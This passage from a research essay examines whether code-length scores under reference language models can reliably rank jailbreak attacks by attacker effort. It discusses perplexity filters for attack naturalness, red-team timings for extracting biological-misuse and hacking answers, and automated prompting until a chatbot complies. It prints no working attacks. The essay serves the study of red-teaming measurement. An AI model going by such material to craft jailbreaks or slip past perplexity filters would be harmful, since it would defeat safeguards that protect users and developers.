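They add 1 to the count of every pair, so that a pair missing from the collection doesn't get zero probability. To score a prompt, they move a window of eight tokens along it and calculate the perplexity of the seven pairs inside. A prompt counts as natural if its perplexity stays below 38,276, or 15.2 bits per token. They chose this limit so that 99.9% of ordinary text falls below it.

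This approach has several advantages. Boreiko and colleagues call the score "LLM-agnostic" because it uses the same table of counts for every target model. They also call it interpretable, because anyone can look up which word pairs make a prompt unusual and which part of the collection those pairs come from. The score doesn't depend on a random seed or a chat template. It also has some psychological support, because reading times follow counts of single words and word pairs more closely than they follow the predictions of large language models.

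A table of pairs can't memorize a long prompt, either. Suppose the collection contains 10,000 copies of one prompt. A pair that occurs 10 million times elsewhere keeps practically the same probability, and only rare pairs change much. If a pair occurs 10 times elsewhere and its first token a million times, the copies raise the probability of the second token given the first from 10 in 1,000,000 to 10,010 in 1,010,000, which shortens the encoding by about 10 bits. A famous prompt's bit count therefore falls noticeably only at its few unusual pairs.

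But the score still depends on a reference, which is now a collection of text and a set of rules for counting. Michaelov and Levy calculated the same statistics from six collections and found differences that the size of the collections didn't explain. The statistics from C4, a broad sample of web pages, matched reading times better than expected. Boreiko and colleagues' counts also depend on Llama 2's tokenizer, and their probabilities for unseen pairs depend on adding 1 rather than another number.

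The window matters even more, because it makes the score depend on the strangest eight-token stretch rather than the prompt's length. The long fictional scene that Burden and colleagues scored is in ordinary English, so it would probably score about the same as a plain question, although it had by far the highest CC of their three examples. The model also doesn't use anything before the previous token. "What is its population?" gets the same score after a conversation about Paris as on its own, so the table of pairs poorly represents a user who is following a conversation.

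Boreiko and colleagues use perplexity to limit how unnatural an attack may look. They measure the attacker's effort separately, as the number of computing operations needed to produce the attack. This separation is sensible because they don't have to assume that natural text is easy to come up with.

### Human time as an outside check

The most direct way to check whether code length measures attackers' effort is to compare it with the time or number of attempts they need. Published attack times vary for reasons that have little to do with wording. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads the UK AI Security Institute's red team, calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". For one model, the team needed about five hours to get answers to requests about biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across recent models from different companies, the time ranged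 from about 30 minutes to five hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

The team's methods have also improved, so six hours in 2026 may indicate a stronger defence than six hours in 2024. A fair comparison with code length would keep the attackers and the type of request the same.

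Automation complicates the comparison further. The Star describes an attack in which the team used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it complied, so hardly any of the work was a person choosing words.

Even with good data on both sides, researchers would have to decide how to convert bits into hours. The two systems the institute compared differed in effort by a factor of about 40. If effort doubles with every bit, as it does for a machine that guesses at random until it succeeds, that factor corresponds to a gap of only 5.3 bits, which a new reference model could easily reverse. If effort is instead proportional to the number of bits, as reading time seems to be, the same factor would separate an attack of 100 bits from one of 4,000 bits, and few changes of reference model would reverse their order. Burden and colleagues assume that simpler input takes the user less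 effort but don't specify how much less.

The existing figures aren't enough to tell which of these possibilities is right. The institute published the times without the wording of the attacks, while Burden and colleagues published code lengths without saying how long each conversation took to devise.

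## How to test whether an effort ranking can be trusted

Checking code length against human effort requires new data on how long attackers take. Checking whether a ranking survives a change of reference model is much easier, because it requires only some recorded conversations and several models to score them. The red-teaming dataset that Burden and colleagues used would do. A researcher could test a ranking of its conversations as follows:

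1. Choose about eight reference models that are as different from each other as possible.
2. Calculate the total bits of the user's messages under each one, with the same template throughout.
3. Measure how well each pair of references agrees on the order, first for all conversations and then for conversations of equal length.
4. Count how often the references reverse a pair of conversations, depending on the gap between them.
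5. Resample the conversations and the references to see how uncertain the results are.
6. Run separate tests for any claim about group averages or about the lowest score in a dataset.

### Choosing and running the references

In the map of 1,018 models in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, models of the same type tend to cluster together. Eight versions of Llama would therefore provide little more evidence than one. The references should differ in family, size, training date and tokenizer, and at least one should not be a neural network. For example:

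| Reference | Released | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 2019 | Small, and older than almost all jailbreaks |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 2022 | Multilingual training text and tokenizer |
| Pythia 6.9B | 2023 | Larger, but trained on text collected before 2021 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | Allows comparison with the published scores |
| Qwen2 7B | 2024 | Different developer and training text |
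| Gemma 3 1B | 2025 | Recent but small |
| UserLM-8b | 2025 | Trained to predict users' messages |
| Bigram counts | 2024 | Can't memorize a long prompt |

Anthropic published the red-teaming conversations in 2022, so GPT-2 and Pythia can't have been trained on them, but the newest models may have been. If the older reference models give similar rankings and the newer ones give different rankings, memorization is one possible reason. The mapping paper detects such leaks by comparing how well a model predicts a text collection with how well it does on benchmarks. A jailbreak researcher could instead compare each reference model's bits per byte on the public conversations and on newly written ones of the same kind.

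The researcher can use Burden and colleagues' template. They should tokenize each conversation as a whole, put a start token before it, and count only the tokens in the user's messages. GPT-2 can process only 1,024 tokens at a time, so leaving out longer conversations avoids truncation. A good first check is to reproduce the published Llama 2 scores. If the new scores differ by more than rounding error, the format or the software differs.

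Scoring everything again with a second template is also worthwhile. If changing the template reverses the order of as many pairs as changing the reference model does, the choice of template adds as much uncertainty to the ranking as the choice of reference model.

### Measuring agreement with Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree by comparing the items two at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

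It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. Here are attacks A, B and C from the invented example at the start, with the counts from models P and S, plus a fourth attack, D:

| Reference model | A | B | C | D | Order, easiest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 bits | 60 bits | 90 bits | 110 bits | A, B, C, D |
| S | 65 bits | 50 bits | 95 bits | 92 bits | B, A, D, C |

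Four attacks form six pairs. The two models order two pairs differently (A and B, C and D) and the other four the same way, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. For the three conversations that Burden and colleagues scored with several references, τ is also 0.33 between zlib and Llama 2, which order one of the three pairs differently. It is 1 between any two of the language models.

Tau is more convenient here than other rank correlations because it converts directly into the share of pairs whose order is reversed. If there are no ties, that share is (1 − τ)/2, or a third in the example. Zlib's whole-byte counts produce many ties, and a variant called tau-b corrects for them.

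With few items, a high tau may be luck. A random order of four target models matches a given order one time in 24.

With many items, the main danger is that two reference models produce similar rankings only because both sets of scores correlate with length. On the red-teaming data, Llama 2's scores have a 0.949 correlation with length. If two references both had that correlation but were otherwise unrelated, tau between them would still be about 0.71, assuming normally distributed scores. A tau of 0.75 on these data would therefore be weak evidence that the rankings share anything beyond length.

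The statistical formula for removing a third variable's effect from tau doesn't work well here. It gives 0.22 for the same two references, although they share nothing except length. It is safer to calculate tau only from pairs of conversations whose lengths differ by less than, say, 5%.

### Finding the smallest gap that holds

Tau is an average over all pairs, while a reader of a published ranking usually wants to know about two particular attacks. The researcher should therefore sort the pairs by their gap under the reference used for the published ranking, and count how often the other references reverse them. The results might look like this invented example:

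| Gap under the published reference | Pairs reversed, average of the other references | Pairs reversed, worst of the other references |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 bits | 36% | 44% |
| 5 to 10 bits | 24% | 33% |
| 10 to 20 bits | 12% | 20% |
| 20 to 40 bits | 3% | 8% |
| 40 to 80 bits | 0.4% | 2% |
| Over 80 bits | 0% | 0.1% |

The most useful number to report is the smallest gap beyond which every reference keeps at least 95% of pairs in order. In this example it is 40 bits. If the real table looked like this one, the order of the four target models in the red-teaming data would be unreliable, because their MCCs are all within 30 bits of each other.

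Each kind of text should have its own threshold. Two plain questions probably need a smaller gap than a question and a cipher do, and a threshold averaged over the two cases would be wrong for both.

Agreement among the references about a single pair of attacks is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose seven other references all rank attack A as easier than attack B. Even if those seven were a random sample of all suitable models, the true share of models that reverse the pair could be as high as 35% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). It would take about 30 references that all agree to bring that limit below 10%. The threshold is more reliable because it is based on thousands of pairs.

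The bootstrap is a standard way to estimate the uncertainty of tau and the threshold. The researcher randomly draws a new sample of the same size from the original conversations, allowing repeats, and recalculates both values. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results for each value form its confidence interval. Drawing conversations rather than pairs matters because the pairs overlap. For instance, 5,000 conversations form about 12.5 million pairs, but each conversation appears in 4,999 of them, so treating the pairs as independent would make the results look much too precise. If some people wrote several conversations each, it is better still to draw people.

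The researcher should then do the same with the references, ignoring any comparison of a model with itself. Eight references are too few for an accurate interval, so it also helps to drop each one in turn and report which removal changes the results most.

### Group averages

Harmful conversations can have higher average CC than harmless ones even if comparisons between individual conversations are unreliable. Suppose the difference between two reference models' scores has a standard deviation of 20 bits and is independent across conversations. Changing the reference then typically shifts the gap between two conversations by 28 bits, but shifts the gap between the averages of two groups of 1,000 conversations by only 0.9 bits.

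Averaging doesn't remove differences that affect one group more than the other. If 10% of the harmful conversations are ciphers, none of the harmless ones are, and a new reference adds 50 bits to every cipher, the gap between the averages grows by 5 bits no matter how many conversations there are. The right test is to match the groups on length and calculate the difference between them under each reference, separately for each kind of text.

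Statistical significance is nearly useless for testing an effort ranking. With more than 250,000 user messages, Creo and colleagues found statistically significant differences in every comparison between conversation types, but judged most of them negligible. They were right to focus on the size of the differences. To test their conclusion that jailbreaks are no more complex than normal conversations, a researcher could check whether the confidence interval for Cliff's delta stays between −0.15 and 0.15 under every reference model.

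### The lowest score in a dataset

MCC is the most fragile quantity that jailbreak researchers report, because it depends on a single conversation, and changing the reference model can change which conversation that is. It is also biased downwards, because the conversation selected under each reference tends to be one that the reference happens to underestimate.

This bias grows with the number of conversations. Suppose that every harmful conversation for two target models should score exactly 60 bits, but the reference model's scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 5 bits. With 22 harmful conversations, the sample size for rejection sampling, the lowest score will be about 50 bits on average. With 6,211, the sample size for context distillation, it will be about 41. This 9-bit difference comes entirely from error and sample size. The actual bias is probably smaller, because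 real conversations differ in complexity and few are close to the minimum.

The minimum also depends on how researchers define harm. In Burden and colleagues' data, the conversation that sets the MCC for rejection sampling has a harmlessness score of −1.93, while those for the other three targets score between −2.13 and −2.52. A cutoff of −2 would exclude the rejection sampling conversation and raise that target's MCC by at least 1.2 bits, even with the same reference model.

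The four minimum conversations don't all lead to the same kind of output. One is a request for sexual talk, and another is a question about how long a body part can stay in a freezer. MCC is defined for a given output, so a fair comparison of target models would use one kind of harm.

Several changes make a claim about minima easier to defend:

- Compare average minima over random samples of equal size.
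- List the ten simplest conversations for each target under every reference, and report how many appear on all the lists.
- Have people check the harm labels of those conversations, since a single wrong label can set the minimum.
- Select each target's simplest conversation with half of the references, and report its average score under the other half.

The last of these largely removes the selection bias, because the references used for scoring weren't used to make the choice. It doesn't help if all the references share an error, for example because they were trained on the same famous prompt.

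### Combining the references into one

Instead of choosing one reference model, a researcher can average the probabilities of several. This is called a mixture code. For k models, it gives a text x the probability

q(x) = [p₁(x) + p₂(x) + … + pₖ(x)] / k

Its code length is never more than log₂ k bits above that of the best model for that text. The proof takes two lines. For any model i,

q(x) ≥ pᵢ(x) / k, because none of the other probabilities is negative

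−log₂ q(x) ≤ −log₂ pᵢ(x) + log₂ k, by taking logarithms and changing the sign

With eight models, the mixture's code length for x is at most 3 bits longer than the shortest of the models' code lengths. It can't be shorter than that code length, because the mixture's probability for x is an average of the models' probabilities, and an average can't exceed its largest term.

Models with different tokenizers can be averaged because each model first calculates a probability for the whole text. For a conversation with several turns, the researcher should multiply each model's probabilities for all the user's messages, then average the products across models. Averaging separately for each message would raise the possible penalty to 3 bits per message, or 30 bits for ten messages.

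A mixture of GPT-2, GPT-3 and Llama 2 gives the three example conversations these counts:

| Mixture | Fictional scene | Code-like string | Two-step request |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three models | 314.6 bits | 109.6 bits | 101.4 bits |
| Without GPT-2 | 314.0 bits | 116.0 bits | 101.0 bits |

The order is the same in both rows, but removing GPT-2 increases the gap between the string and the request from 8 bits to 15. Using a mixture replaces the choice of a reference model with the choice of which models to include. The theorem limits how many more bits the mixture can assign than its best member, but it doesn't limit how much the ranking can change after adding a model that gives one of the attacks far fewer bits.

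The mixture is especially vulnerable to memorization. If seven models assign 1,200 bits to a famous prompt and the eighth, having memorized it, assigns 60, the mixture assigns 63. In the risk score that Burden and colleagues propose, a conversation's weight under the mixture is the average of its weights under the eight models, so the model that assigns it the fewest bits dominates the average. The median of the eight bit counts would ignore one outlier, though it might not correspond to the code length of any probability model. Reporting both is sensible because a large difference between them shows that one or a few models assign the text unusually few bits.

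Solomonoff's universal predictor is a mixture of the same kind, but with unequal weights. Its code length exceeds that of any model in the mixture by at most −log₂ w bits, where w is that model's weight. The weights depend on which universal machine is chosen, so adding more models doesn't remove the need for a choice.

### Which models can still score a prompt

A reference model has to provide the probability of text it didn't generate. The leading commercial services mostly don't offer this. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the documentation for one of its main APIs, describes an option to return log probabilities for the tokens a model generates, but not for the prompt. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which explains how to send requests to Claude in OpenAI's format, lists the log probability setting as ignored.

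Giving a model each partial prompt and looking up the user's actual next token among its predictions would only partly get around this, because OpenAI provides real values only for the 20 most likely tokens. Any other token has a probability of at most 1 in 21, so it adds at least 4.4 bits to the code length. The missing values therefore belong to the surprising tokens that contribute most to the code length of an unusual prompt.

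Older models that could score prompts are disappearing. OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, says GPT-3 davinci shut down on 4 January 2024, so nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the GPT-3 row of the table that Burden and colleagues published. It is also unclear which model produced that row. In July 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* announced that programs requesting "davinci" would automatically get a newer model, davinci-002, from the shutdown date onwards. Burden and colleagues published their paper in 2024 and don't say when they produced their GPT-3 scores. If they did so after the switch, the scores probably come from davinci-002 instead of the original GPT-3.

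The replacement was due to shut down on 28 September 2026, and by November OpenAI no longer listed it among upcoming shutdowns, so it has probably gone too. The remaining GPT-3.5 models were due to shut down in September and October, so the pilot tests with GPT-3.5, which Burden and colleagues cited as evidence of robustness, can't be repeated either.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, don't have this problem. Together AI, a company that hosts such models, returns log probabilities for the prompt if the user asks it to repeat the prompt and include them. Researchers can also run the models themselves with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. FuriosaAI's *OpenAI-Compatible API with Logprobs* describes the vLLM setting that returns prompt log probabilities. A local copy is better for a published study because a hosted service can change its software or numerical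 precision without changing the model's name.

Researchers who rely on open-weight models can't check whether a ranking holds under the most capable commercial models. This matters less because larger models' code lengths tend to match human reading times less well. GPT-2 is weak by current standards, but its files will give almost the same scores in ten years.

### What a study should publish

Other researchers can rescore a ranking only if they know exactly what its authors scored and how. A study should include:

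- the text of every conversation, including the target model's replies, with its harm label
- a checksum for each reference model's files, along with the numerical precision and the version of the software
- the template, character for character, with the start token and the rule for conversations that are too long
- the length in bytes of every user message and its code length under each reference
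- the tau values, the reversals by size of gap, and the smallest reliable gap with its confidence interval
- the results from every reference the researchers tried, including any that gave a different order

Publishing the text of an attack that still works may be irresponsible. Creo and colleagues warn that academic papers describing sophisticated jailbreaks could enable widespread harm before developers adapt. Researchers can withhold such attacks and publish only the scores, but they should give a total for each message instead of a value for each token. With precise values for each token, someone with the same open-weight model could reconstruct the prompt by finding, at each step, the token whose probability matches. The researchers could also offer to score the withheld attacks with any reference model that others suggest.
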